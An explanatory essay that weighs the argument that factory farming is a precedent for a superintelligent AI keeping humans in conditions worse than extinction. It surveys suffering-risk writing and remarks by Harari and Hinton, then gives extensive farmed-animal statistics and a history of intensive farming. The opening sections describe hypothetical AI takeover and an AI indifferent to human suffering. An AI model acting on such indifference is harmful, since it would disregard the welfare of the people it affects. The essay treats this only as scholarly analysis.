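# Factory farming as a precedent for fates worse than extinction

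## The argument and the terms it uses

Factory farming means raising animals at high density, mostly indoors, with housing, feed and breeding chosen to lower the cost of the product. These farms hold tens of billions of animals at any one time. Since about 2016, several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have treated them as a precedent for what AI could do to humans. Humans have overwhelming power over chickens, and have used it to breed them in enormous numbers rather than wipe them out. The chickens' conditions follow largely from the price of eggs and meat. If an AI system one day had roughly the same relationship to humans as humans have to chickens, extinction might not be the worst possible outcome for humans.

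In steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Humans keep farmed animals alive, in very large numbers, because the animals are useful.
2. Cost mainly sets the conditions in which the animals live.
3. Many of the resulting lives are bad, perhaps so bad that it would have been better had they never begun.
4. A powerful AI might be as indifferent to humans as humans are to farmed animals.
5. Such an AI might find humans useful.
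6. So humans might survive under it in conditions worse than extinction.

The first three premises describe the present world, and observation can support or undermine them. The fourth and fifth are conjectures about a kind of machine that nobody has yet built. Both are qualified by "might", so the conclusion must be too. Accepting every premise therefore means accepting that the outcome is possible, but it gives no indication of how probable it is.

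The list also omits a step. Premise 2 is about farms, but the conclusion depends on a more general claim that when an agent keeps sentient beings for use and gives their welfare no weight, the way of keeping them that uses the fewest resources will tend to make them miserable. This may be true of chickens but false of most other beings an agent might keep. Much of the theoretical dispute is about this claim.

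### What the words mean

A being is sentient if it can have experiences that feel good or bad. Premise 3 fails if farmed animals are not sentient. A tomato greenhouse also packs living things together under artificial light to save money, but this doesn't harm the tomatoes because, as far as anyone knows, they feel nothing. The usual scientific view is that farmed animals do feel. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites a committee of the US National Research Council, which held that at least all vertebrates should count as capable of pain. However, Yuval Noah Harari, a historian at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argues in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yuval Noah Harari* that nobody can prove any mind conscious except their own. He says people rely on social convention instead, and many who are sure their pets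 are conscious still refuse to extend that convention to cows or pigs.

Welfare is how well or badly an animal's life goes for the animal itself. It differs from output, since a hen can lay an egg nearly every day and still be miserable.

An indifferent agent has goals that give no weight, for or against, to the welfare of the beings it affects. Humans fit this definition only roughly. Tobias Baumann (2017), who writes for the Center for Reducing Suffering, points out that most people don't approve of animal suffering as such, but want tasty food whose production involves it. People with some sympathy for animals still built factory farms, which if anything makes the farms a stronger precedent for what an agent with no sympathy might do.

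Instrumental preservation means keeping beings alive only because they help to achieve some other goal. It can end when someone finds a more efficient substitute for them. Sotala and Gloor report an argument of this kind from a writer named West, who calls people "not evil, just lazy". West argues that animal farming is widespread because it is the most efficient way to produce meat, so if meat grown from cell cultures became more efficient, the same laziness could lead people to stop farming animals. But West also thinks the desire for efficiency could cause suffering elsewhere, for instance in game worlds with sentient characters.

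In most of these discussions, three kinds of housing represent factory farming as a whole. A battery cage is a small, bare wire cage that holds several laying hens. A gestation crate is a stall in which a pregnant sow can stand and lie down but cannot turn around. A broiler shed is a closed building where thousands of broilers, or chickens raised for meat, live loose on a floor covered with bedding until slaughter.

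### Fates worse than extinction, and suffering risks

A fate worse than extinction is an outcome in which a population survives in conditions so bad that not existing would have been better. Many people already believe something similar about individuals. Sotala and Gloor cite a survey of severely ill hospital patients, most of whom rated being incontinent, depending on a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed as worse than death. Those patients had mostly only imagined the states they were judging. Better evidence comes from several countries where voluntary euthanasia is legal and people in such states have chosen to die.

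The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew up a chart that sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly, with "hellish" as a grade of severity beyond "terminal". He gave no concrete examples of hellish outcomes, but Sotala and Gloor think a whole civilisation could plausibly suffer one. Max Daniel used the same chart in a talk at a conference in Boston, published as the Foundational Research Institute's *S-risks* (2017), and his real-life example of a severity worse than death was the battery hen. He told the audience that we commonly think her life is so bad that it is better not to bring her into existence, which is premise 3 in its strong form. Daniel presented this as common ground and gave no argument for it, but the conference menu was largely vegan, so his audience may have been more likely than most people to agree.

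Sotala and Gloor define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as one where an adverse outcome would bring about "severe suffering on an astronomical scale", vastly more than all the suffering on Earth up to now. Under this heading they distinguish three types of outcome:

- In an astronomical suffering outcome, a fraction of the population at some time suffers hellishly, and the population is so large that even this fraction outweighs all the suffering in Earth's history. The majority may be perfectly happy.
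- In a net suffering outcome, people whose lives are mostly suffering outnumber, at some point in time, people whose lives are mostly happy.
- In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, the unhappy lives outnumber the happy ones when one counts everybody who will ever live. Things never get better, or never enough to make up for what happened.

The reasoning behind the second and third types is a deliberately crude sum, which scores a predominantly happy life as +1, a predominantly unhappy one as −1 and never existing as 0. If 60 people in a population of 100 are unhappy and 40 are happy, the total is −20, which is worse than an empty world's total of 0. The sum ignores how intense the misery is, and many moral theories don't allow adding lives up this way. Those that do still differ on which outcomes are tolerable. On Sotala and Gloor's account, a classical utilitarian, who treats happiness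 and suffering as symmetrical, could accept astronomical or net suffering in exchange for a still greater amount of happiness, and would reject only the pan-generational case outright. Someone who holds that no amount of pleasure makes up for torture would not accept that exchange.

A farm of humans could easily meet either "net" definition without being a suffering risk, because only the definition of a suffering risk sets a minimum amount of suffering. Suppose an AI kept all eight billion people now alive in conditions as bad for them as a battery cage is for a hen, and suppose premise 3 is right about the hen. This would be a net suffering outcome by the crude sum, and worse than an empty planet. It would become a pan-generational one if the AI continued until the farmed lives outnumbered all the happy ones in human history. But farms today hold more than eight billion chickens, so the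 suffering could hardly exceed all past suffering on Earth by a vast margin. The AI would have to breed humans across many planets or for a very long time to reach that scale.

Baumann's *S-risk FAQ* (2017) classifies risks by whether they are suffering risks, existential risks, or both. Existential risks are risks of wiping out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtailing its potential. His example of both is uncontrolled AI. An empty universe is only an existential risk, and suffering built into the computer programs of an otherwise thriving civilisation is only a suffering risk. A permanent human farm confined to Earth would also be only an existential risk, although for the people on the farm it would be far worse than an empty universe. This is because the classification depends on whether the suffering is astronomical, not on whether survival is worth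 having.

Animal farming today falls short of the threshold for the same reason. Baumann (2018) writes in *A typology of s-risks* that a suffering risk would have to exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude, so farming does not count as one that has already come true. In the FAQ, he still calls farming "structurally similar" but smaller. Daniel, in the Foundational Research Institute talk, describes suffering risks as about as severe as factory farming and larger in scope.

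### Suffering that nobody is aiming at

This structure is one of three in Baumann's typology. Incidental risks arise when an efficient way of reaching some goal creates a lot of suffering, though nobody is trying to cause it. Those responsible may be indifferent, or they may prefer a painless alternative in theory but be unwilling to pay for it. Baumann's examples include economic production, experiments on sentient beings to gain knowledge, and entertainment that uses them. Agential risks arise when someone wants to do harm, whether out of sadism, hatred or a desire for revenge, or to carry out a threat in a conflict. Natural risks involve no powerful agent. Wild animals already starve and get eaten in nature, and if that were happening across many planets, it would be a natural risk. If humans spread wildlife to those planets, Baumann would count the result as incidental.

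Farming is Baumann's own example of the incidental kind. The cost of producing an egg explains why hens are kept in cages and why the cages are the size they are. Malice does not explain either, though it may well be why a worker kicks a hen.

This matters for the comparison with AI because the usual worry about AI is also about indifference. Daniel thought it very unlikely that anyone would create an AI whose ultimate goal was suffering. He was concerned that an AI with some unrelated goal might cause suffering because doing so helped it achieve that goal. Factory farming is evidence that this can happen when the powerful party is human. It provides very little evidence about agential risks, such as an AI threatening to torture people to extort something from a rival.

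Baumann warns that all the scenarios on his list are informed guesses, and that people tend to think an example is representative because it comes easily to mind. Factory farming comes to mind very easily, but its vividness is not evidence that bad futures, if there are any, will look like farms.

### Who has drawn the comparison

Harari brought the comparison to a wide readership. In a passage reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, he writes that anyone who wants to know how super-intelligent cyborgs might treat ordinary humans should start with how humans treat animals. He grants that the analogy is imperfect but defends it as the best one people can observe rather than imagine. In a passage from his book *Homo Deus*, quoted in Capitalist Imperialist Pig's blog post *Talk to the Animals* (2017), he suggests that people have begun to care about so-called lower life forms "perhaps because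 we are about to become one". The Financial Times reviewer took the same idea from the book in *Planet of the Apps* (2016), asking whether computers will "treat us tomorrow as we treat chickens today".

Daniel, Baumann, and Sotala and Gloor all discussed factory farming in 2017 in writing on suffering risks, where the beings in the chicken's place are mostly artificial minds rather than humans, as in Harari. Baumann thinks people may create such minds in large numbers because they are economically useful, and may fail to notice or care whether they suffer. He finds these conditions "strikingly similar to those of factory farming". Sotala and Gloor describe three ways a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could cause suffering: it might build worker programs that feel pain, run simulations with sentient beings inside them, or pursue a disastrously flawed version of human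 values. Keeping biological humans as livestock is not one of the three. These works therefore support the general lesson that usefulness plus indifference can produce suffering, but they support premise 5 much less than their references to farming might suggest.

The best-known recent version of the comparison is even further from the argument. In June 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of the neural networks behind current AI, told the podcaster Steven Bartlett that anyone who wants to know what life is like below the apex intelligence should "ask a chicken". The Singju Post's *Godfather of AI* (2025), a transcript of the interview, shows that Hinton was discussing AI getting rid of people, though the remark has since circulated without this context and can sound like a warning about being farmed. He had just said that a superintelligence would have so many ways to get rid of people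 that there was no point in speculating about them, and that we should prevent it from ever wanting to. Earlier he had described the danger as AI "deciding it doesn't need us", whereas farmers do need chickens. His fear is closer to the standard reply to premise 5, that a superintelligence would have no use for humans, than to premise 5 itself.

### Which evidence bears on which premise

We can test premise 1 by counting animals. If the animals are alive because they are useful, most of them should belong to the few species that people eat or milk, and their numbers should rise and fall with demand. Cases where a substitute appeared are a stronger test, because they show what happened to working and farmed animals once people could do without them. These cases also bear on how long premise 5 could stay true of humans.

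The evidence relevant to premise 2 is the history of how animals moved indoors, along with farm accounts and economic models. The history can show whether farmers moved them to cut costs or for other reasons, and the accounts can show at what point better welfare starts to cost money. If the cheapest system turned out to be comfortable for the animals, premise 2 would still hold but would not support premise 3. Breeding records are relevant to both premises because the industry has changed the animals as well as their housing.

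Premise 3 needs several kinds of evidence. Experiments on confined animals can show what they feel and want, and studies on working farms can show how common injury and deprivation are. To establish that a life is worse than no life, one also needs estimates of how much of it the animal spends in pain, and a philosophical judgement about how to weigh that pain against the rest of the life.

Welfare laws and buyers' pledges test the comparison in premise 4 because they show how indifferent humans are. If people will pay for better housing for hens, farming is a less pure example of indifference than the argument assumes. But we can't infer what an AI will care about from facts about hens. That part of premise 4 has to be supported by AI research, and the missing general step and most of premise 5 by theory.

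## How many animals are kept and killed: census figures and estimates

People slaughtered about 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, roughly eleven for every human alive. Governments report their numbers to the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO), and Faunalytics, a research group that works for animal advocates, adds them up every year. According to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), the total rose by 1.85% from 2023, about twice as fast as the human population.

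Our World in Data's *How many animals get slaughtered every day?* (2023) breaks down the FAO's figures for 2021 by species:

| Species | Killed in 2021 | Killed per day |
|---|---|---|
| Chickens | 73.8 billion | 202 million |
| Ducks | 4.3 billion | 11.8 million |
| Pigs | 1.4 billion | 3.8 million |
| Sheep | 617 million | 1.7 million |
| Goats | 501 million | 1.4 million |
| Cattle | 332 million | 0.9 million |

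About nine in ten were chickens. Ducks were still second in 2024, at 4.2 billion, and outnumbered pigs, sheep and cattle combined.

The table fits premise 1, that humans keep these animals alive because they are useful, but it is a weak test because the FAO only counts species that people use. Change over time is a better test. Our World in Data (2024) reports that the number of land animals killed for meat has risen continuously for 60 years, in a series that starts in 1961. Chickens account for most of the rise. According to the news site Sentient Media, the average person's yearly consumption of chicken rose from 2.86 kg in 1961 to 16.96 kg in 2022, while pork rose from 7.97 kg to 13.89 kg and other meats hardly changed. The human population also grew, from about 3.1 billion to 8 billion, so people ate roughly fifteen times as much chicken by weight in 2022 as in 1961. The number of birds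 grew by less than that because each bird became heavier, but farmers still bred many more chickens to meet the demand.

The number of animals killed doesn't follow demand perfectly. Pig slaughter dipped in 2019 and 2020, when swine fever spread through Asia and farmers culled their herds. People still wanted pork, and its world price rose by 40%.

The totals are less exact than they look. Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2025) gives a total of 85.4 billion for 2023. The growth rate in the 2026 edition implies about 86.3 billion for the same year, probably because the FAO had revised its data in between. The difference is larger than the number of cattle and goats killed in a year. The duck figures are even less reliable. The 2025 edition has 3.1 billion ducks killed in 2022, over a billion fewer than the table above has for 2021, and it seems unlikely that duck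 slaughter really fell by a quarter for one year.

### Killed in a year and alive at one time

How many animals are alive at any moment depends on how long they live. If a population is steady, then:

number alive = number killed per year × lifespan in years

Suppose one farm has room for 1,000 broilers, another has room for 1,000 dairy cows, and both are always full. A broiler lives for about six weeks, so the first farm raises about 8.7 flocks a year (365 ÷ 42) and sends about 8,700 birds to slaughter. A dairy cow lives for several years. If the average is five, the second farm sends 200 cows to slaughter each year. The farms hold the same number of animals, but the broiler farm adds over 40 times as many to the slaughter statistics.

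Applying the same formula to the 76.3 billion chickens that the FAO recorded as slaughtered for meat in 2023 gives a rough figure of 8.8 billion broilers alive at one time worldwide (76.3 billion × 42/365). *Forecasting farmed animal numbers in 2033*, McKay and Shah's 2025 report for the think tank Rethink Priorities, estimates 10.1 billion. However, a reader commenting on the report pointed out that the FAO also publishes the number of live chickens, which was 27.2 billion in 2023. Subtracting 8.4 billion laying hens leaves 18.8 billion, nearly twice the report's estimate.

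If 18.8 billion were right, the average meat chicken would live for about 90 days. Some slow-growing and backyard birds live that long, but six or seven weeks is normal on an industrial farm. The commenter suspected that the FAO's count of live chickens was too high and that some of the slaughtered birds were old hens or breeding stock rather than broilers. Nobody in the exchange settled the matter. Even for the most numerous farmed land animal, published figures for the number alive differ by a factor of almost two.

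*Global Farmed & Factory Farmed Animals Estimates* (Anthis and Anthis, 2019) puts the total number of farmed land animals alive at 31.0 billion. Anthis and Anthis produced this estimate for the Sentience Institute, a US research organisation.

The number of animals alive at any one time is the better guide to how much suffering, if any, there is on farms, because it accounts for how long the animals live. A thousand places occupied all year amount to a thousand animal-years, whether one animal or nine pass through each place. The number killed is better for measuring harms that happen once per animal, such as a bad death. A footnote in Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) mixes the two measures by adding an estimate of the fish alive on farms to the number of land animals killed in a year and presenting the sum as annual deaths.

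### What the totals leave out

The FAO's slaughter figures don't include male chicks killed by the egg industry. Males of laying breeds produce no eggs and too little meat to be worth feeding, so commercial hatcheries usually kill them within a day of hatching. If farmers replace the world's 8.4 billion laying hens roughly every 18 months, about 5.6 billion new hens must hatch each year, along with about as many males. Some males survive because villagers often raise them for meat and a few countries have restricted the killing, but perhaps several billion are still killed each year, more than the number of pigs, sheep, goats and cattle slaughtered.

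The FAO series also leaves out animals that die of disease or accidents before slaughter, according to Our World in Data's *Number of other animals slaughtered to produce meat* (2026). If 5% of broilers died in the shed, that would add 4 billion deaths a year. Faunalytics notes that for some species, few countries report numbers or the records have gaps. All of these omissions make the true number of deaths higher than the official one.

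### Turning tonnes of fish into numbers of fish

The FAO publishes the weight of fish that each country produces, but not how many fish there were. To get a number, one has to divide the weight by that of a typical fish. Mood, Lara and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually*, did this for every category of farmed fish in the FAO's data. Farms produced 4.59 million tonnes of Nile tilapia in 2019, which is 4,590 billion grams. The researchers estimated that the average tilapia weighed between 338 and 530 grams at slaughter, so:

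- 4,590 billion g ÷ 530 g ≈ 8.7 billion fish
- 4,590 billion g ÷ 338 g ≈ 13.6 billion fish

Adding up the ranges for all categories gave 78 to 171 billion farmed fish killed in 2019, with a midpoint of 124 billion, up from 13 billion in 1990. Every year since 2006, the midpoint has exceeded the number of farmed birds and mammals killed.

The number of fish killed for a given tonnage depends heavily on their size. Farms produced 2.6 million tonnes of Atlantic salmon in 2019, but a salmon weighs about 5 kg, so this was only around 480 million fish. The pond loach, farmed almost entirely in China, weighs 10 to 26 grams, so the 358,000 tonnes produced came to between 14 and 36 billion fish. Loaches were less than 1% of farmed fish by weight but about a fifth by number. They also account for much of the uncertainty in the world total. A different method, which infers slaughter weights from the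 maximum size a species can reach, gives only 2.5 to 4.1 billion loaches for 2018.

The tonnages are official, but Mood and colleagues assembled the weights from 237 fish sizes in 159 documents, and had a species-specific estimate for only 81% of the tonnage. When they stopped ranking the sizes by quality and used nearly all of them, the range widened to 66–269 billion fish. They could check three species against government surveys of fish farms. The salmon and trout weights agreed well with the surveys, but for US channel catfish the survey data doubled the lower weight, which halved the highest estimate of catfish numbers.

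Other estimates broadly agree. Fishcount's *Numbers of farmed fish slaughtered each year* extends the same work to 2022 and estimates 130 billion, with a range of 86 to 180 billion. The Sentience Institute's midpoint for 2019, given in Our World in Data's *Animal Welfare*, is lower, at 77 billion, but its range of 29 to 149 billion overlaps heavily with that of Mood and colleagues. Fishcount estimates from 2015 data that 73 to 180 billion fish are alive on farms at one time, and Anthis and Anthis estimate 38.8 to 215.9 billion.

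None of these figures includes fish that die before harvest. Case studies of Nile tilapia farming in Asia and Africa found that 30 to 50% of the fish died in the final stage of rearing. The figures also leave out fish raised as live food for other fish. One system for farming mandarin fish, a predator popular in China, supplies 4,500 newly hatched carp for each mandarin fish. If every farm did this, the 674 million mandarin fish killed in 2019 would have eaten about 3 trillion carp. It is doubtful that every farm does, but the example shows how many fish a count of animals slaughtered for food can miss.

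Two of the same researchers, Alison Mood and Phil Brooke, used the same method to estimate that fishing fleets caught between 1.1 and 2.2 trillion wild fish a year on average from 2000 to 2019. The estimate covers only recorded landings, so it omits illegal catches and fish thrown back dead. More than a quarter were anchoveta, a small fish from the coasts of Peru and Chile whose catch varies enough to change the world total by hundreds of billions from year to year. In 2010, over half of all wild-caught fish, by number, went into fishmeal and fish oil, much of which feeds farmed animals.

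Wild fish are also useful to humans, but this has not made them more numerous, because fleets catch them without breeding replacements. The wild catch has been roughly flat for years while fish farming has grown steeply, and according to Faunalytics, farmed fish overtook the wild catch by weight in 2013. Premise 1 therefore needs a qualification. Usefulness increases a population when the user has to breed it, and the fall in horse numbers after cars and tractors arrived suggests that the increase lasts only as long as the use does.

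### Shrimps and insects

Farmed invertebrates may outnumber all farmed vertebrates, though it is less certain that they can feel. McKay and Shah cite an estimate of 230 billion shrimps alive on farms at any time. They forecast that the number killed each year will rise by 73%, or 230 billion, between 2023 and 2033, which implies that about 315 billion were killed in 2023. An earlier estimate for 2017, made by dividing total tonnage by the weight of individual animals, was 213 to 530 billion shrimps and prawns.

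Insects are harder to count because the industry is new and, as Animal Charity Evaluators' *Farmed Animals* notes, data on the number killed are lacking. McKay and Shah expect farms to kill 4.8 trillion black soldier flies and mealworms in 2033, with a 90% interval from 1.6 to 17.8 trillion. They estimate the number alive at one time at 476 billion, with a range from 127 billion to 1.9 trillion. The outcome depends mostly on whether insect companies can make money by selling large volumes of cheap feed. The forecast excludes crickets, silkworms and honeybees.

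McKay and Shah's figures for the present are less clear. A rise of 4 trillion to reach 4.8 trillion implies that farms killed about 800 billion insects in 2023. But they also put the rise at more than 900%, which implies fewer than 480 billion. They call the forecasts "rough-and-ready" and are slightly more confident in the ranking (shrimps, then fish, then broilers) than in any particular number. That seems right, though for insects even the ranking is uncertain.

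### The share on factory farms

The United States has the best data on how many of its animals live on factory farms. The Sentience Institute estimates the share from the government's Census of Agriculture, which records how many animals live on farms of each size. It applies the Environmental Protection Agency's definition of a concentrated animal feeding operation, which is roughly a farm that confines animals for at least 45 days a year and holds more than a set number of them. The thresholds for a medium-sized operation are 300 cattle or 37,500 chickens. The institute then divides the number of animals on farms above the threshold by the total number of animals.

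By this method, 99% of US farmed animals were on factory farms in 2022. Our World in Data puts the share at over 99% for chickens raised for meat and for turkeys, over 98% for laying hens and pigs, and 75% for cattle. The cattle figure includes some animals that spend much of their lives on pasture, because 45 days of confinement is enough to count. The overall figure mainly reflects chickens, since there are so many of them.

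The agency wrote its definition to regulate water pollution, not animal welfare. Anthis and Anthis point out that a farm with 37,500 chickens might not meet this definition because of how it handles its waste, although most people would call it a factory farm. The thresholds also ignore floor area, so the data don't show how crowded the animals are.

The data are much weaker outside the United States. Anthis and Anthis estimate that 74% of the world's farmed land animals live on factory farms, or about 23 billion of the 31 billion alive at one time. They warn that this estimate relies heavily on figures from the Worldwatch Institute, an environmental research group, whose methodology is unclear. Our World in Data calls the estimate reasonable because the global share should be lower than the US share, but almost any figure below 99% would meet that condition.

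Including fish raises the share to 94%. Our World in Data takes a central estimate of 111 billion farmed fish and assumes that all of them live on factory farms:

(23 + 111) ÷ (31 + 111) ≈ 94%

The 94% figure depends mostly on what counts as a factory farm for fish. If only half of farmed fish lived on factory farms, the share would be 55%, and if none did, it would be 16%. Anthis and Anthis base their classification on what they know of how farmed fish live, but acknowledge that data on conditions are limited and that no standard definition exists. They count both a carp in a village pond and a salmon in a crowded sea cage as factory-farmed. The 74% figure is a rough estimate whose source is poorly documented.

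The definition also limits what we can infer about welfare from any such share. 80,000 Hours' *Factory farming*, a guide from a careers charity, describes a factory farm as one with generally poor welfare and many animals in a small space. If poor welfare is part of the definition, we can't use the number of factory farms as evidence that animals fare badly, since someone had to judge that before counting them. A definition based only on confinement and herd size makes the count easier to check but leaves open how the animals fare. Slaughter totals are even less informative about welfare. New Zealand kills almost one cow a year for each of its inhabitants, and most of its cattle graze outdoors, but the FAO's figures don't distinguish them from feedlot cattle.

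## How animals were moved indoors: the historical record, 1920s to 1970s

Until the 1920s, farmers could not keep chickens indoors for long because the birds went lame. Chickens need ultraviolet light to make vitamin D, and without that light they developed a condition called leg weakness. In the early 1920s, researchers at the University of Wisconsin found that adding vitamin D to feed prevented leg weakness, and cod-liver oil, a rich source of it, soon became a standard supplement. Boyd (2001), in *Making Meat*, a history of the American broiler industry, calls confinement "a critical first step" towards industrial production. By 1928 a researcher in Ohio was writing that nobody could raise chicks in quantity without confining them, because farmers could control temperature, ventilation and hygiene only indoors.

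Piglets reared on concrete became anaemic because they lacked iron, some of which they would otherwise have got by rooting in soil. In the 1930s, British farmers learned to give piglets soil or iron supplements, or to paint the sow's teats with an iron solution.

Feed was another obstacle. Soybean meal was a good source of protein, but animals fed only on plants grew poorly. They needed something in fishmeal and meat that nutritionists called the "animal protein factor", and *Organic Acids and Potential for Modifying the Avian Gastrointestinal Tract* describes how the growing chicken industry ran short of fishmeal in the 1940s. In 1948 chemists identified the factor as vitamin B12. An article from the Alicia Patterson Foundation, which funds journalists, explains that the drug company Merck had extracted it from a microbe and could now make it in fermentation vats. Microbes in animals' guts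 also make B12, so hens in a yard could get some from manure, which was out of reach for hens kept on bare wire. The need for B12 mainly limited the use of cheap feed, though, since farmers who could get fishmeal could keep birds indoors without the manufactured vitamin.

Crowding also spread infection. Pullorum disease, a salmonella infection that hens pass to their chicks, destroyed as much as half the flock on the Delmarva Peninsula, an early centre of broiler farming in the eastern United States. The main remedy was testing under the National Poultry Improvement Plan, which the federal government set up in 1935. State agencies inspected breeding flocks and hatcheries so that breeders could remove infected birds. By 1975 only 0.0008% of chickens tested had antibodies to the disease. Vaccines protected birds against several viruses, and Merck's sulfaquinoxaline controlled coccidiosis, a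 common parasitic disease. Kirchhelle (2018), in *Pharming animals*, a global history of antibiotics in food production, identifies sulfaquinoxaline as the first antibiotic officially licensed for routine use in poultry feed, in 1948.

None of this eliminated disease from the sheds. Marek's disease, a viral disease that causes cancer in chickens, led to the condemnation of up to a fifth of US broiler flocks in the 1960s, before researchers developed a vaccine. According to Boyd, the commercially important change was that the industry reduced deaths to a manageable and predictable level, around 5% for broilers, and could treat them as a cost.

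The remaining obstacle was labour. In 1940, raising a thousand American broilers took an average of 250 hours of work, but by 1955 it took 48. Electricity reached much of the rural South in those years and powered feeders and the brooders that kept chicks warm. Incubators with thermostats had already replaced broody hens, and electric light kept laying hens productive through the winter. British pig farmers redesigned their buildings to save work. By the mid-1960s, they could inspect pigs from overhead catwalks, drop feed onto the floor and remove dung through a central slatted passage. Each pig had about 6 square feet, down from 14 in the 1920s.

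### The antibiotic growth effect

The best-known of the new inputs came out of the search for cheap B12. Lederle Laboratories, a division of American Cyanamid, made the antibiotic aureomycin by growing a microbe in vats, which left behind a mash. Two of its researchers, Robert Stokstad and Thomas Jukes, wanted to know whether the mash could supply the animal protein factor. They kept hens on a diet just good enough for their eggs to hatch. The chicks were so depleted that they usually died within two weeks unless their feed supplied what they lacked, so they were a sensitive test of any supplement.

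Stokstad and Jukes (1950), in *Further Observations on the "Animal Protein Factor"*, reported that chicks grew more on the microbe cultures than on even the best dose of vitamin B12, so B12 could not be the only ingredient in the mash that promoted growth. The other ingredient turned out to be the antibiotic aureomycin. A group at the University of Wisconsin had reported a similar effect with other antibiotics in 1946, but hardly anyone had noticed.

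Accounts of the size of the effect differ widely. Boyd says the Lederle chicks gained 10% or more in weight. The magazine Undark puts the difference at 60 grams, while Scientific American's *Riots, Rage, and Resistance* says the animals grew 50% faster than those given B12 from other sources. When Jukes sent samples to state agricultural colleges, researchers there reported that young pigs grew three times as fast, but the drug had also cured those pigs of a bloody diarrhoea that would have killed them.

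Much of this variation probably reflects how sick or badly fed the animals were to begin with. In poultry experiments in the late 1970s, antibiotics improved weight and feed efficiency by 5% or more, depending on the drug. Scientists have not agreed on why antibiotics promote growth, but one explanation is that the drugs suppress mild infections in the gut. If so, they should help most in dirty, crowded sheds.

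Jukes applied for a patent on feed containing the mash in September 1949. Time magazine reported the discovery when he and Stokstad presented it at a chemists' convention in Philadelphia, and demand grew so quickly that Lederle was soon selling the residue by the tank car. The US Food and Drug Administration approved antibiotics as feed additives in 1951. According to *Unveiling the Impact of Antibiotics and Alternative Methods for Animal Husbandry*, farmers didn't need a veterinary prescription to use them. West Germany also licensed them in 1951, followed by Britain in 1953, the Netherlands in 1954 and France in 1955. American farmers fed their animals about 490,000 pounds of antibiotics in 1954 and 1.2 million pounds in 1960. By the 1970s, all commercial poultry in the United States received antibacterial drugs in feed.

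### Which inputs were necessary

Indoor farming was possible without antibiotics, but it took better buildings or a willingness to lose a lot of pigs. British farmers built large indoor piggeries between the world wars, more than a decade before they could buy penicillin. One near Warrington was designed for 4,000 pigs. These farms had terrible trouble with disease. By 1936 Sandy McGuckian, a producer in Northern Ireland, was losing 40 to 50% of his pigs. He then halved the death rate without antibiotics. He reared piglets on pasture in insulated huts, and at eight weeks moved them to a new fattening house with walls up to the roof between pens, to stop infection spreading through the air.

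The drugs also did not cure some of the costliest diseases of indoor pigs. In the 1950s, the one that worried British farmers most was then called virus pneumonia. It rarely killed pigs, but it made them about 25% less efficient at turning feed into meat. To found healthy herds, some breeders removed piglets from the womb under sterile conditions and reared them in incubators.

Access to antibiotics was not enough to make farms intensive, either. *Toxic confusion*, a history of antibiotic regulation in West Germany, reports that uptake there was slow at first because many farms were small and didn't specialise in animals. *Rethinking the History of Modern Agriculture* (Woods, 2012) disputes the usual account of a one-way shift in Britain after the Second World War from small mixed farms to large specialised ones. Some modern commercial farms kept pigs outdoors. Richard Roadnight, an Oxfordshire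 farmer, kept sows in fenced paddocks with huts made from old air-raid shelters. His feed and housing costs were very low, and one study found that farms using his system consulted vets 90% less often than conventional ones. By the 1960s, about 5% of British breeding sows lived this way. The system needed light, well-drained land, which many pig farmers didn't have.

In 1969 the British government's Swann Report recommended restricting antibiotic growth promoters because of the risk of antibiotic resistance. The European Union banned them completely in 2006, as *Phage Therapy Beyond Static Pharmaceuticals* recounts. Indoor farming continued after the ban, so these farms did not need growth promoters to survive.

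However, the ban did not stop farmers from using antibiotics in feed to prevent disease. *Do weaner pigs need in-feed antibiotics to ensure good health and welfare?* (2017) describes this as still common around weaning on Irish pig farms. *Removing prophylactic antibiotics from pig feed* (2019) reports a trial that removed these drugs from the feed of indoor pigs. The researchers made some simple changes to management but spent nothing on better housing, and found no major health problems. Staff did give the young pigs twice as many injections and probably watched them more closely, so medicated feed had to some extent been a substitute for attention from staff.

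The European experience shows that established indoor farms could do without growth promoters, but not that farmers would have built as many in the 1950s without the drugs. By 2006, farmers had better vaccines and decades of experience with ventilation, and they had already paid for many of the buildings.

Vitamin D is the input most likely to have been necessary, at least for chickens, because the only alternative was ultraviolet light. A leading poultry nutritionist wrote in 1958 that the industry would not have developed without vitamin D. Farmers also needed to control infection, but they had several ways to do it. Growth promoters mainly made production cheaper. American estimates of how much output would fall without antibiotics in feed ranged from 8 to 20%. A loss that size would matter a great deal to farmers with thin profit margins, but it would hardly be enough to make them move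 their chickens back outdoors.

### Wages, grain and contracts

These inputs made it possible to bring animals indoors, and the cost of labour gave farmers one reason to do it. Kirchhelle writes that medicated feed and water promised to reduce the expensive work of caring for animals individually, and that governments in western Europe wanted to free farm workers for industry. In the United States, wages also influenced where the industry grew. Boyd attributes the concentration of broiler farming in the South partly to a surplus of rural workers for the processing plants.

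Cheap grain was another reason. American farmers grew 2.3 billion more bushels of corn in 1965 than in 1930, on about 30 million fewer acres, and soybean production rose by almost 800% between 1941 and 1966. Feeding these crops to chickens turned the crops into something that supermarkets could sell for more. In Britain during the Second World War, people needed the cereals that had fed indoor pigs. The national pig herd shrank by 65%, and most of the remaining pigs lived in back yards and on mixed farms. So large-scale indoor farming probably depended on plentiful grain, but being close to it mattered less. The South has produced more than four-fifths of American broilers since the 1960s, even though it doesn't grow enough feed for them.

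The third explanation is the contract between farmer and processor. Since the early 1960s, companies that own hatcheries, feed mills and processing plants have controlled as much as 90% of US broiler production. The company delivers day-old chicks every seven or eight weeks, along with feed and medication, and the farmer provides the shed, labour and energy. The farmer's pay depends on how much chicken the flock produces per pound of feed, compared with other farmers' flocks. A farmer who gives birds more room to move may therefore earn less, because exercise uses up feed. But contracts were partly a result of the technical changes. Boyd thinks rapid gains in productivity made hatching, feeding and slaughter harder to coordinate, which gave companies a reason to control all three.

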